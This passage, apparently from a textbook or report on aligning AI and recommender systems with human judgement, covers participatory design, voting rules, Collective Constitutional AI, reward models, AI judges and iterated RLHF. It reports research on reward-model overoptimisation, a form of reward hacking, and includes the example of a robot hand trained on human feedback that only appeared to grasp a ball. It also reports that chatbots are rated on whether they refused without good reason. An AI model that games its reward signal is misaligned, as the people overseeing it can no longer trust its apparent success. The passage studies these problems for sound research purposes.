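| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per recipient organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the half that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Gini index (0 = equal shares, 100 = one takes everything) | 68 | 42 |
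| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, so an even distribution is not much of an achievement by itself. It's more impressive that the algorithm sent food to poorer areas without longer journeys. However, this was a simulation, and a field trial was only planned. The study shows that the new method could do better than busy dispatchers, but not that participation caused the improvement, because it didn't include a comparison with an algorithm whose designers chose the weights without asking anyone.

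Participation changed people's views. Everyone said the effort to include several groups made them trust the algorithm and the non-profit more, and eight people became more sympathetic to the non-profit. Staff discovered that they had been using different criteria, with some favouring mid-sized organisations and others large ones. They had also assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but some volunteers gave equal weight to the recipients' needs. One volunteer trusted the non-profit less after she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food. These findings come from interviews with a small group who had helped build the system, so they are weak evidence of how other people would react.

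### How the rule decides the outcome

Suppose five people rank three proposals for a feed, P, Q and R. Three people rank them in the order P, Q, R, and the other two in the order Q, R, P. If only first choices count, P wins by 3 votes to 2. A Borda count gives 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third, so Q wins with 7 points to P's 6 and R's 2.

| Proposal | From the three | From the two | Total |
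|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 6 |
| Q | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 7 |
| R | 3 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |

Q now wins 7 to 6, although nobody has changed their mind. Counting first choices gives the two people their last choice, and would do so even with a majority of only 51 to 49. The Borda count picks a proposal that everyone ranks first or second, but the three can fairly complain that P loses even though a majority prefers it to Q.

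Borda helps only fairly large minorities. With *a* people in the P camp and *b* in the Q camp, P gets 2*a* points and Q gets *a* + 2*b*. Q wins only if 2*b* is greater than *a*, so its supporters must make up more than a third of the total. A tenth of the users would lose under either rule. The points also don't reflect how strongly people feel, so a person whom P would seriously harm gives it the same 0 as someone who mildly dislikes it.

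Voting weights can reverse the result again. If each of the three has a double vote, P wins by 12 points to 10. Removing R from the list of options also makes P win, by 3 points to 2, so whoever decides whether R is on the list decides the winner. Participants should therefore be able to propose options of their own.

People can also vote dishonestly. If two of the three P supporters pretend to prefer R to Q, P wins with 6 points to Q's 5. Lee and colleagues reply that this is unlikely to work in their system, because each person's model votes on many donations that nobody can predict. They accept that only real use can test this.

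A simple precaution is to count the same votes under two rules. If the winner changes, the designers' choice of rule decides the outcome, and they should be able to defend that choice to the people who lost.

### A constitution from public votes

Some rules for combining judgements give small groups a veto. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) used such a rule to write principles for a language model. They built on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training a model to follow a written list of principles called a constitution.

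The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They could not match the sample by race because the survey company did not track it. They also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, of which the researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense and statements they considered irrelevant.

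Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their votes, one nearly twice as large as the other. A statement's score, called group-aware consensus, was the share of one group that agreed multiplied by the share of the other. If 90% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller one agree with a statement, roughly 65% of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement failed if fewer than about 72% of either group agreed. Huang and colleagues set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own.

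*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That is too simple for the two opinion groups, since each could block what the other wanted, but it describes what happened to smaller minorities much better. If 2% of people in each group had a serious objection that nobody else shared, they could lower agreement in each group by only two percentage points. Even with a veto, a minority could stop a principle but would still need others' support to get one adopted. In this case the majority gave that support, and the public constitution included a principle about accessibility for people with disabilities, which Anthropic's constitution did not specifically cover.

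Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions:

- **Ability:** the models did about equally well on general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the other) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%).
- **Social bias:** the public model scored lower for bias on all nine dimensions tested, including disability.
- **Political opinions:** its answers matched those of every US political group slightly less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion.
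- **Human ratings:** raters found the two about equally helpful. A second rating differed by 22 points, which was only just statistically significant. The paper labels it "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it's unclear which model did better.

The lower bias is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the model follows the public's principles. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of that, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had yet to investigate it for particular principles. The process also left the model to decide what to do when two principles conflict. People often disagree most about those conflicts, so the vote may have left out the hardest decisions.

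### Public input without power

OpenAI has tried something similar with its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. A model that applied the Spec to the same answers agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

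Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. It adopted some, deferred others and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance, so the adopted changes could affect deployed models. OpenAI announced the results before adding these changes to the Spec, so the results do not show how models behaved afterwards.

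OpenAI could reject any proposal, so the exercise was external input rather than a human component. OpenAI also never asked participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. Holstein said at the National Academies workshop that projects involve front-line workers and community members but rarely give them real power over how to measure an AI system, and that criticism fits this kind of exercise. Such participation can make a company's decision look more legitimate than it is.

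OpenAI's defence is that participants judged individual answers and could not see wider risks, such as large-scale political manipulation. That is a good reason to let a company refuse some changes, but not to give it the final say on all of them. A better arrangement would make the public's answer final on agreed questions and require the company to publish a reason for refusing any other change.

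*WeBuildAI* went further by having each participant's model vote on every recommendation, but staff held almost half the votes and a dispatcher made the final choice. Most participants wanted a dispatcher, who might know things the algorithm didn't account for. However, according to the paper, closed design is cheaper, and it is appropriate when everyone agrees on the metric.

Panels can be unrepresentative even when they have power. The food study had few participants and little ethnic diversity, and OpenAI's participants all had to read English. Even a representative sample of 1,000 people will include only about ten from a group that makes up 1% of the population, too few to show how its members differ. If the system affects that group most, the designers should recruit more of its members and report their answers separately.

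### When lay feedback worsens a fairness score

Giving people power can also make the measured results worse. Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, asked 58 people without specialist training to review a model's decisions on loan applications. Participants could mark each decision as fair or unfair and change how much each fact about the applicant counted. The researchers retrained the model on this feedback, both for the whole group and for each person, and measured the effects with seven fairness metrics. In a second study, 66 people could see how their feedback affected fairness as they gave it.

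Yokota and Nakao, two of the co-authors, later wrote in *Stakeholder Participation in AI Auditing* (2025) that the feedback could worsen fairness scores if people relied on personal criteria, such as economic indicators, instead of accepted fairness norms. Suppose, for example, that a lender accepts 60% of men and 50% of women. One common fairness metric divides the lower rate by the higher, which gives 0.83. If reviewers say that income should count for more, and women in the data earn less, the retrained model might still accept 60% of men but only 42% of women. The score would then fall to 0.70, although no reviewer intended to treat women differently.

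A lower score does not prove that the feedback was wrong, because there are more than 20 fairness metrics and they often conflict, so a change that worsens one may improve another. Taka and colleagues wanted to involve lay people partly because experts have no agreed way to choose among the metrics. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, which used a simpler model, lay feedback improved the one metric tested.

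Even so, a panel should not be able to vote away someone else's protection from discrimination. Designers can first set fixed limits, such as the 80% rule for hiring rates described earlier, and let people decide everything within them. In the example, the lender would reject the retrained model because its ratio of 0.70 is below the 0.8 limit, then ask the reviewers what else might reflect an applicant's ability to repay.

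### Recording who lost

Yokota and Nakao warn that people may distrust a system if nobody explains how it weighs their preferences, and that minorities may see the process as unfair. A record of each decision helps with both problems. The food-donation system produced part of such a record automatically by showing the dispatcher how each group had ranked every recommended recipient. One volunteer hoped staff would reconsider when they saw that other groups disagreed with them. A staff member said she might use the rankings to break a tie.

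The record should also cover decisions made before and after the vote. Huang and colleagues removed the statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because their model had no way to do so. That was a reasonable technical judgement, but it meant the public never voted on the idea. They published the anonymised input and the code used to create the constitution, so outsiders could check such choices.

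For the five people who ranked P, Q and R, the designers could record that Q beat P by 7 points to 6 under a Borda count, but that P would have won on first choices. They would note that the group of three was overruled and explain why they preferred a compromise. They should also state what new evidence would reopen the question and how an affected person can appeal.

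## Turning judgements into a signal the optimiser can use

An optimiser needs a score for every output it considers, but people can judge only a tiny share of them. The short-video platform Kuaishou attaches a satisfaction question to about 0.5% of video views, and viewers click on fewer than 2% of those questions (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). That is less than one answer per 10,000 views.

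Designers have several ways to use a small number of human judgements more efficiently. Reward models and survey-prediction models estimate how people would have judged outputs they never saw. Preferential Bayesian optimisation picks the most useful question to ask next, so people have fewer to answer. An AI judge grades outputs in people's place, after its developers have checked its grades against human ones. All of these methods can give the optimiser a wrong number, so designers may also set hard limits that exclude some outputs whatever their score.

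### Reward models

A reward model usually learns from people's choices between two answers to the same request. It gives each answer a score, and a formula called the Bradley-Terry model turns the two scores into a probability. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Equal scores give a 50% chance that a person prefers A. If A scores 1 point higher, the chance is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%. A 2-point lead gives 88%, and a 3-point lead gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 9 and 8 give the same chance as scores of 1 and 0. A high score therefore shows that people would probably prefer the answer to a lower-scoring one, not that the answer is good.

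Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices people made more probable. The penalty for each comparison is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the model gave A a probability of 73%, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. In the second case, training narrows the gap between the scores. This method is attractive for qualities such as tone, which people recognise but can't measure.

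The formula assumes that one score per answer is enough. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the scores imply they prefer A to C 88% of the time. People may instead prefer C to A because they notice a different quality when they compare those two, in which case no set of scores fits. The formula also can't distinguish a crowd in which everyone slightly prefers A from one in which 73% always want A and 27% always want B.

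This second problem gets worse when the optimiser uses the scores. The standard training objective, which Li and colleagues set out, rewards a high score and subtracts a penalty, scaled by a number β, for moving away from a reference version of the system. The best solution multiplies each output's probability in the reference version by e^(score/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

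Suppose the reference version gives A and B equally often and A scores 1 point higher. With β = 1, the trained system gives A 73% of the time, which matches the share of people who prefer A. With β = 0.1, it gives A e^10, or about 22,000, times as often as B, so the 27% who wanted B almost never get it. A large β avoids this and limits how far the optimiser can exploit errors in the scores, such as the preference for long answers described earlier, but it also makes the system improve less where the scores are right.

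A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model. It uses the same formula to adjust the main system directly, raising the probability of preferred outputs relative to the reference version. This means one fewer model to train and maintain, but the method makes the same assumptions about people's choices.

### Predicting survey answers

Feeds need a different source of judgements, because users scroll past items one at a time and seldom compare them. A platform can instead ask a few users about one item, for example whether it was worth their time, and train a model to predict the answer for everyone else. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a current example:

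1. The platform chooses viewing sessions at random and asks how well a video matches the viewer's interests, on a scale of 1 to 5.
2. It reweights the answers to correct for the way it chose the sessions and for people who didn't reply.
3. It reduces each answer to yes or no.
4. It trains a small model to predict a yes. The inputs include predictions that the main ranking model already makes, such as how likely the viewer is to share the video.
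5. It adds the small model's prediction to the formula that ranks every video.

Surveying randomly selected users has an advantage over relying on clicks and "see less" buttons. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) note in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that a small fraction of users often produces most of that activity, and that organised groups can game it. Their paper reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which already used surveys about individual items.

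The predictions are only moderately accurate. Meta reports that its model was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the rule of thumb it replaced. When the model predicted that a video matched someone's interests, it was right 63.2% of the time. One platform at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explained about 4% of the variation. A signal this weak may still help on average over millions of views, but it is a poor guide to what one person thinks of one item. A survey model that reuses the main model's predictions also has little basis for distinguishing two videos with similar predicted clicks and watch time, unless it has other information about their content.

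People who answer a survey question may differ from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 keen users and 1,000 reluctant users are asked whether they like a video, and 80% of the keen users and 40% of the reluctant ones do. Half of the keen users answer, but only a tenth of the reluctant ones. Of the 600 people who answer, 440 (73%) like the video, compared with 60% of all 2,000 users.

*USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes TikTok's correction. A second model predicts each user's chance of answering, and the platform weights each answer by 1 divided by that chance. In the example, a keen user's answer counts twice and a reluctant user's counts ten times, which brings the estimate back to 60%.

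The correction helped most, as it should, for the quarter of users least likely to answer. Yu and colleagues measured how often the model gave a higher risk of dislike to a video that a viewer disliked than to one that a viewer didn't, and for these users the figure rose from 71% to 85.5%. But even these users had answered, since the predictions could only be checked against answers. The method cannot show what people who never answer think, and it fails if users ignore the question because they disliked the video. Yu and colleagues also leave the problem of random answers to later work.

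The timing of a survey can also exclude people. Kuaishou shows its question only after a viewer has watched at least seven seconds or half of the video, so people have seen enough to judge, but anyone who swiped away at once is left out. Li and colleagues defend the survey by showing that viewers who chose "dissatisfied" also engaged less than usual with the video, which is good evidence that people weren't answering at random. However, a survey that always agreed with behaviour would add no new information, so designers should look most closely at the cases where the two disagree.

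Users' answers also depend on how the question is worded. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop had often found that asking whether a post made the user angry got very different answers from asking whether it would make people angry. "Worth your time" is a low bar, and in practice it doesn't separate items that were somewhat worth it from those that were very much worth it. YouTube dealt with a similar problem by making most of the answer options superlatives, up to "absolutely outstanding".

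Because answers depend on wording, designers can also manipulate the result by trying out questions until an innocent-looking one supports a change they already wanted to make. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the question "good for the world" because its answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. Even if the purpose was sound, the users answering didn't know what their answers were for. Designers can guard against such manipulation by deciding on the question, and the reason for asking it, before they see how the answers would change the ranking.

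### Choosing the weight

A prediction has no effect until it enters the ranking score. Yu and colleagues multiply each survey prediction by a weight and add the result to the scores for other behaviour, such as likes and follows. A simple feed might use

score = chance of a click + w × predicted survey value

where w is the weight. Suppose that the first of two items has a click chance of 0.30 and a predicted survey value of 0.20, and the second has 0.20 and 0.50.

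| Weight w | First item | Second item | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | First |
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.30 | First |
| 1/3 | 0.367 | 0.367 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.45 | Second |

The second item scores 0.10 lower on clicks and 0.30 × w higher on the survey, so it ranks above the first once w passes one third. A platform that sets w at 0.2 can truthfully say it uses its readers' judgement, but that judgement doesn't change the order of these two items.

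Inaccurate predictions raise the weight needed. A weak model tends to predict close to the average for every item. If it predicted 0.30 and 0.40 for these items instead of 0.20 and 0.50, the second item would outrank the first only when w was above 1. Designers therefore have to recheck the weight when they replace the survey model with a better or worse one, even if nobody's opinion of the feed has changed.

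Setting the weight w means deciding what matters, but platforms often treat it as a statistical problem. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms often want the weights that bring the most users back over the long term, but have no agreed way to find them. If a platform tunes w for that purpose, the survey becomes another way to raise the existing metric, and readers' judgement counts only as far as it keeps them returning.

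A better approach is to set the weight by asking people about cases like the one in the table. Readers see both items, with the predicted clicks and survey answers explained, and decide which the feed should rank first. If they choose the second, w must be above one third. A few dozen such choices would narrow the range considerably and show whether any single weight fits. One weight might not fit if, for example, readers accept a low survey value in entertainment but not in health advice.

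A weight may still be too small to affect training, because survey answers are so rare that clicks and watch time can swamp them when one model learns from both. To avoid this, Kuaishou trains a separate set of parameters on the survey answers, then uses direct preference optimisation to pull the main model's outputs towards the result. A later section covers field tests of whether such scores improve a feed in use.

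### Preferential Bayesian optimisation

Some systems serve one person with a particular result in mind, so they cannot learn from many people's judgements. A designer adjusting nine settings with five possible values each faces 1,953,125 combinations, far more than anyone could look at. Preferential Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding a good combination from a small number of comparisons.

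The system shows the person a few results, and the person picks the one they prefer. The system uses these choices to estimate how much the person would like every other combination of settings, and how uncertain each estimate is. It then chooses the next results to show, balancing combinations with high estimates against those with uncertain ones. For example, if one combination has an estimated quality of 7, give or take 0.5, and another has 6, give or take 3, the second might be as good as 9 and is worth showing. The person compares again, the system updates its estimates, and this repeats until the person is satisfied.

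The argument for the method is that it uses people's time carefully and that people compare things more reliably than they rate them in isolation. In *The Human in the Infinite Loop*, Ou, Buschek and colleagues (2022) built such a system and found that the cycle often failed to produce a good result. The system was meant to simplify 3D models by removing polygons, the small flat shapes that make up their surfaces, without spoiling how the models looked. In each round, it generated four versions of a model from nine settings, and the user rated each from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent), or gave a 0 to skip a faulty one. The software then turned the four ratings into six pairwise preferences.

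Two professional 3D artists used the system in their daily work for three months. In 415 of 549 runs, they stopped after the first round without asking for any optimisation. Only 16 of the other 134 runs (12%) ended with a satisfactory model. In a laboratory study, 20 people, most with no experience of 3D modelling, completed 200 runs of up to 11 rounds, and 97 of those runs ended satisfactorily. Ratings should have risen as the system learned, but Ou and colleagues found a clear upward trend in only four of the 79 laboratory runs that lasted at least four rounds.

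The artists' ratings help to explain why. In one round, an artist gave two identical models a 4 and a 1, which the software would treat as a preference for one over the other. An artist also gave a wheel the top rating without noticing that its back was broken, because the screen showed it from the front. One artist said that his ratings depended heavily on what he had seen before, and that he sometimes stopped giving higher scores because he had changed his objective. The method assumes that a person has stable preferences, but this artist's changed during the task. Later results also suffered by comparison with earlier ones, and an artist said it was frustrating to see worse versions after a partly good one.

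Ou and colleagues blame the failures on mistakes and biases in human judgement that the software amplified. Their evidence fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because they didn't compare the system with one that picked versions at random. Some runs may have failed because no combination of settings could produce a good model. The 12% may also understate how useful the system was, if the artists stopped many of the other runs early because the first version was good enough. The study is weaker evidence against systems that ask people to choose between two models, because its participants gave ratings instead.

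Their proposed remedies, none of which they tested, include letting people save earlier results and return to them, highlighting what has changed since the last round, and occasionally repeating an earlier result to check for consistency. Repeats take little effort and let designers measure how much a person's ratings vary. If a person's ratings of identical models often differ by a point, the optimiser should not treat a one-point difference between two versions as a preference.

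### AI judges calibrated against people

The last method uses a language model as the grader, which can apply written criteria to thousands of outputs at little cost. Its grades need checking, because the order of the options can bias its choice and small changes in the wording of its instructions can alter its grades.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks for a language model's outputs. A language model suggests criteria, which the developer edits. The tool then writes several candidate checks for each criterion. Some are code, which suits criteria such as a length limit, and others are instructions to an AI judge, which suit vaguer criteria such as tone. Meanwhile, the developer marks a sample of outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that agrees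 best with those marks.

The tool measures agreement by coverage, the share of bad outputs that the checks reject, and by the false failure rate, the share of good outputs that they reject. Shankar and colleagues graded every output from two tasks themselves, then tested the tool on those tasks and compared it with an automated method that chose its own criteria.

| | Medical summaries | Product descriptions |
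|---|---|---|
| Outputs (bad ones) | 84 (27) | 100 (49) |
| Coverage, EvalGen | 33% | 73% |
| Coverage, automated criteria | 33% | 49% |
| False failure rate, both methods | 10% | 39% |

Letting a person choose the criteria helped a lot on one task and gave the same result with fewer checks on the other. EvalGen used only 16 human grades per task, which is encouraging for anyone with little time for grading.

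The medical result also shows why a single agreement figure can mislead. The checks rejected 9 of the 27 bad summaries and accepted about 51 of the 57 good ones, so they agreed with the human grades about 71% of the time. A judge that accepted everything would have agreed 68% of the time but caught none of the bad summaries. Developers should report coverage and false failures separately, and measure both on outputs that they did not use to choose the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), for example, describes a judge that did far worse on the full suite than on its tuning sample.

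Human grades are not the right standard for every criterion. Several developers who tried EvalGen said they couldn't judge word counts as well as a program could. Calibrating a word counter against their guesses would make it less accurate. It is better to use code for what it can measure exactly and human grades for criteria that need judgement.

### Criteria that change during grading

Calibration assumes that people know what they want before they grade. Shankar and colleagues watched nine experienced developers use EvalGen and found that this was often untrue. The developers needed criteria to grade the outputs but worked out those criteria by grading, which the researchers call criteria drift.

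Five of the nine developers wanted to add criteria after seeing a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, in the standard task, which was to extract the names of well-known people and organisations from tweets, two developers started with the rule that every extracted item must be a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most were. They may have come to understand the task better, or they may have lowered the standard to what the system could manage. The new wording doesn't show which, so developers should record the reason whenever they change a criterion.

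Written criteria can also hide a disagreement. Two developers wanted no hashtags in the output and received the same check, which looked for the # character. One was happy for the system to turn "#Nike" into "Nike", but the other didn't want Nike extracted at all. More grades couldn't fix the check for the second developer, because every candidate check the tool had written was based on the same reading of the rule.

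When asked whether the checks matched their grades, the developers gave answers from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4. Shankar and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to the developers' uncertainty about their own criteria. They doubt that more time would have resolved this uncertainty, because the developers changed their criteria in response to the outputs, and a new model or prompt produces new outputs. This is plausible, but a study of nine people who had at most 40 minutes with the tool can't establish it.

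Grading should come before writing criteria. One developer thought that everyone should see at least 20 examples before choosing criteria, and both of those who graded first found it useful. Once they have written the criteria, they can review their early grades. Each grade should be stored with the version of the criteria behind it, so that nobody later calibrates a judge on a mixture of old and new standards. People should not be forced to grade consistently. One developer twice marked an output as bad only to match his earlier grades, so the tool received a judgement he no longer held.

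### Hard limits instead of a blended score

The developers in that study did not want to treat all criteria alike. One said some failures were tolerable, but other criteria "must absolutely pass". A weighted sum cannot express that requirement, because a large enough gain on one part of the score makes up for any loss on another.

Suppose the feed from the table uses a survey weight of 0.5 and subtracts 0.5 times the chance that an item contains dangerous medical advice. A third item has a click chance of 0.60, a predicted survey value of 0.50 and a 30% chance of containing such advice. It scores 0.60 + 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.70 and beats the second item, which is harmless and scores 0.45. A hard limit that excludes anything with more than a 5% chance of dangerous advice would remove the third item, however likely people are to click on it.

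Limits are also easier to explain and check than weights. People affected by a system can say what it must never do without knowing the rest of the formula. But the optimiser gains nothing by staying well below a limit, so if the limit is 5%, an item with a 4.9% risk ranks as if it had none. Too many limits may also leave nothing to show.

A hard limit also works only as well as the check that enforces it. If the checks on the medical summaries had been used as a hard limit, they would have let through 18 of the 27 bad ones. The checks on the product descriptions would have blocked about 20 of the 51 good ones. Shankar and colleagues note that a check that runs before users see an output should rarely reject good outputs, because each rejection may make the system try again while the user waits. Their tool had a single cap on these false failures across all criteria. A developer asked for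 separate caps, which would let a team accept more false failures from checks for dangerous advice than from checks for style.

A recommender with limits on what it can show still needs a score that reflects what people want, because it has to rank everything the limits allow. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that a rule against promoting false information does not determine which true stories a news recommender should select.

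## Asking again as the system changes

A reward model learns from judgements of outputs that an earlier version of the system produced. Training against it changes the system, which then produces outputs that no judge has seen. Suppose people compare a chatbot's answers about medicines and usually prefer an answer that mentions one or two side effects to one that mentions none. The reward model learns to favour answers that mention side effects. After training, the chatbot lists fifteen of them and gets a high score, although nobody has said whether they want that many.

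Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat this as a statistical problem called distribution shift. They show that the shift makes the estimate of the reward model's parameters inconsistent, so the estimate can stay wrong however many judgements of the old outputs people add. The problem also occurs with real judges. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers compared versions of a chatbot from several points in its training, and their ratings did not match the predictions of models trained on earlier preferences.

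The usual remedy is to collect new judgements of the current outputs, retrain the reward model and train the system again. Training a language model on people's preferences is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the repeated version is called iterated RLHF. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production systems rarely do this only once.

### How far old judgements reach

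In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured how long a fixed reward model remains useful. They needed far more human judgements than they could afford to buy, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised a language model against each one, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

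The curves depend on how far the language model has moved from its starting version. The measure of this is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the trained model gives, take the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become, then average over its answers. If every answer has become 20 times as likely, the divergence is ln 20, or about 3. Writing *d* for the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted two formulas:

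- **Best-of-n sampling**, where the system writes *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score: gold score = *d*(*a* − *bd*)
- **Reinforcement learning**, which changes the model itself: gold score = *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*)

Here *a* sets the early gain and *b* sets how quickly it wears off. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, the best-of-n score peaks at 1 when *d* is 2, falls to 0.75 at 3, and returns to its starting value at 4. Under the second formula, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

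More judgements gave better gold scores and less overoptimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data, so a designer can't use the curves to work out how many judgements to collect. Gao and colleagues also found that a penalty for moving away from the starting version had much the same effect as stopping early, although they warn that this may depend on their settings. Dropping the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to methods that do without one, such as direct preference optimisation, with GPT-4 as the judge.

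The second formula also gives an estimate of how much asking again helps. If the system covers the same total distance *d* in *k* equal steps, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by *bd* ln *k*. At the distance where a single run has lost its whole gain, two rounds would end with a score nearly twice the single run's best. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so going from four rounds to eight gains no more than going from one to two. The estimate assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues left both assumptions for others to check. The estimate also implies that new rounds do not reduce regressional Goodhart, the part of the gap that comes from ordinary noise.

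### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the repeated procedure and compared ways of carrying it out. They trained a small language model with 410 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model again took the place of people. Each round had five steps:

1. The current language model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
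2. The gold model chose the better answer in each pair.
3. The researchers combined these choices with those from earlier rounds, or used the new ones alone, and trained a new reward model with 70 million parameters.
4. They used this reward model alone or combined it with earlier ones.
5. They chose a version of the language model to start from and trained it against the result for 6,000 steps.

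They did this for four rounds. They ran almost every set-up with eight random seeds, which vary the chance elements of training, but used four for one set-up because it took so much computing. Every 300 steps, they compared the reward model's scores with the gold model's on 2,000 instructions that neither kind of training had used.

| Choice | Options they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which judgements to use | The newest; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; all of them | Using all of them worked best |
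| Which reward model to use | The newest; the average or the lowest score of all so far; one with averaged parameters | Little difference with small reward models |
| Where to start training | The original model; a point between earlier versions; the latest version | The original model was safest |

The gap between the two scores narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but in the fourth it stayed positive even when the divergence was large. Most methods gained little after the third round, and every method still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth. Average scores hid part of this overoptimisation. In every round, the distributions of the two models' scores moved apart again at large KL divergences.

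Pooling old judgements with new ones seems to help mostly by adding data. By the fourth round, the pooled set held 4,000 judgements and the newest-only set held 1,000. A sample from all four rounds that was no larger than a single round did only slightly better than the newest judgements alone.

The choice of starting point mattered because errors accumulated. When each round continued from the latest version, the language model overoptimised in the first two rounds. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four, despite a newer reward model each time. Starting from a point between earlier versions did better on average, but did not fix the runs that had gone badly wrong. Restarting from the original model avoided the problem but discarded whatever the last round had achieved. Larger reward models, with 160 million parameters, made the alternatives to restarting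 more competitive.

*Qwen-CUA* (2026), on a model that operates a computer, reports the same practice in a real development project. The model's developers collect new examples where the last version failed, including some from people. They then start each supervised run from the same earlier checkpoint, so that improvements carry over through the data and the new model does not inherit the old one's faults.

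### What changes when the judges are people

The gold model in these experiments applies the same standard from the first round to the fourth, unaffected by fatigue or persuasive answers. This matters most for the finding about pooling, because judgements made to a fixed standard don't go out of date. People revise their criteria, as the developers who used EvalGen did within 40 minutes, and a pooled set would then mix judgements made to different standards. The simulation also leaves out judges' errors. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that only appeared to grasp a ball. Asking the same people again from the same camera angle would not have corrected that error.

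Other simulations give reasons for caution about new rounds. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) studies a bias that training had amplified until nearly every answer from the best model showed it. Later rounds, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, reduced the amplification but also reversed some of the improvement in quality. Most of the new comparisons were between two biased answers, which diluted the earlier evidence in favour of the bias but couldn't show whether the judge would prefer an unbiased answer. Designers can get that information by pairing some current answers with answers from an older version.

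Studies with real people are encouraging but hard to interpret. Crowdworkers in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* clearly preferred chatbots trained on repeatedly refreshed judgements to those trained on a fixed set, but the refreshed training also used about 20% more data and better settings, so freshness may explain only part of the difference. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), where people asked agents to build towers, the researchers ran two rounds as a proof of concept, adding the second set of judgements to the first. They left open how best to alternate between training and asking for judgements.

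The largest recent example is from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in social chat apps. Trained annotators ranked each version's answers, and the developers used these rankings as the main signal for the next version. Some of the annotators' questions changed as new faults appeared, but two stayed throughout: whether the model had refused without good reason, and whether it was repeating a stock phrase. Keeping a few questions fixed is a good idea in any loop, because without them developers can't compare one round with the next.

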